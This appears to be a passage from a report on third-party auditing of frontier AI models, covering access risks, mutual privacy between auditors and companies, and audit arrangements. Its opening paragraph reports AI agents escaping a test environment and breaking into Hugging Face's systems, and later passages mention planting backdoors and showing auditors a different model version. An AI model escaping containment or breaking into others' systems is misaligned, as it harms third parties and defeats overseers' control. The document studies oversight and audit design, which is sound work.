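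Outside access can be narrow even after a serious incident. AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the only outside investigation in August 2026. According to Goyal and colleagues, it sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days to answer seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They had 18 person-days in total, less than the 20 days a single evaluator would have under the EU's guideline, although investigating an incident is a different job from testing a new model.

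### Protecting the model and the auditor's tests

Outside access creates security risks. Meta's LLaMA weights, for example, leaked after the company sent them to approved researchers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, rates these risks for different kinds of access, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

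The report rates permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, because an intruder could use it to plant a backdoor or remove safeguards. Queries are among the least dangerous, but still carry a medium risk of theft through distillation. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after an evaluation add to the danger at every level of access. The report therefore recommends that evaluators ask only for the access their task requires, and use security keys and accounts that expire automatically.

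The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Google supported the project, which excluded open-weight models and government testers. Some recommended measures protect the company but disadvantage the auditor. For example, logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing their queries may catch a thief, but it also lets the company see the tests.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define this as a problem of mutual privacy. Let *P* be the information that one side wants to keep private and *R* the information that it requires from the other. Both sides have a problem when

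P(company) ∩ R(auditor) ≠ ∅ and P(auditor) ∩ R(company) ≠ ∅

The auditor and the company each need something that the other wants to hide. The auditor may need activations that the company considers secret. The company may need proof that the auditor is following the agreed rules, and the easiest proof is a record of every test.

Auditors have good reasons to keep their test questions secret. If a company stores the questions, they could end up in its training data and spoil the test. Questions about weapons or hacking can also be dangerous in themselves. Some companies promise certain customers not to store any data, but an auditor may have no way to check this.

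Software in some Volkswagen cars recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and adjusted the emission controls for it. An AI company runs the model itself and usually knows who is testing it, so it could show auditors a different version from the one it sells without having to detect the test.

Researchers have proposed several compromises:

| Method | Main cost | What stays exposed |
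|---|---|---|
| A secure room at the company | Travel, supervision and staff time | Whatever auditors remember; their tests, if the company can watch the computers |
| A research API with access to internals | Building an interface that is flexible and safe | The tests; parts of the model, if auditors can combine outputs to rebuild them |
| A mock model on which auditors write tests for the company to run on the real one | Delay whenever a result calls for a new test | The tests, because the company approves the code |
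| A neutral intermediary that sees both sides | Finding one that both sides trust | Both sides' secrets, if the intermediary has a leak |
| Cryptographic proofs that an audit ran correctly | Heavy computation for large models | The tests, in the designs that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed |
| A secure enclave (confidential computing) | Special hardware, with both sides online at once | The model's architecture, in an early trial; more if someone attacks the chip physically |

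Secure rooms are the most practical choice for deep access now, because they need no new technology. On-site inspection has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues also argue that auditors may be less likely than employees to take know-how to competitors, since AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers. But a room in the company's own building does little to keep the tests secret from the company.

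Enclaves are the best long-term prospect for protecting both sides, but the early trial could run only standard benchmarks. A government institute could act as the intermediary sooner. It does not compete with the companies and can handle secret tests, but it would have to protect any weights it held as securely as the company does.

Some improvements would be easy to make. For example, a company could give every version of a model an arbitrary code number, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest, so that auditors and customers can compare versions without learning how the model works. They would still have to trust the company to number the versions honestly until somebody found a way to verify this.

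Keeping audit methods secret from the company can also make an audit less effective. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Auditors could keep the final test questions secret and still discuss their general approach with the company's engineers.

### What really divides the two sides

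People who accept all of this can still disagree about how much risk a particular model adds. Publishing a model makes little difference if criminals can already download an equally capable one, but it could make a great deal if the model would be the first that anyone could download with a dangerous ability. Since open models trail closed ones by several months, one possible compromise is for a company to withhold its best model at first and publish it once open models have caught up.

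That compromise requires someone to measure the model's abilities before release, and the measurement will be uncertain. This uncertainty is a stronger reason against publishing weights than against offering an interface, because the company can later restrict an interface but cannot recall published weights. Supporters of open weights can fairly reply that delay has drawbacks too, since outside researchers may find faults that the company missed.

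The other disagreement is about whether auditors are independent if the company controls their access. Most outside evaluations are voluntary, so a company that dislikes an auditor's terms can refuse. It may also set the questions, watch the tests and decide what the auditor publishes. Some companies are moving towards embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with deep access. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026. Goyal and colleagues contrast this with a larger number of outside auditors who have less access but more independence.

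Someone can therefore support keeping weights secret but oppose letting the company decide who inspects them. Shevlane anticipated this objection and suggested that other bodies could decide who gets access, or that governments could regulate those decisions. Giving the decision to a government creates a similar problem if officials favour certain companies or exclude foreign researchers.

A legal right of access would help auditors more than a voluntary promise. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf, so they do not need an invitation from the company. Academic researchers not appointed by a regulator still need the company's permission, unless they can download the weights.
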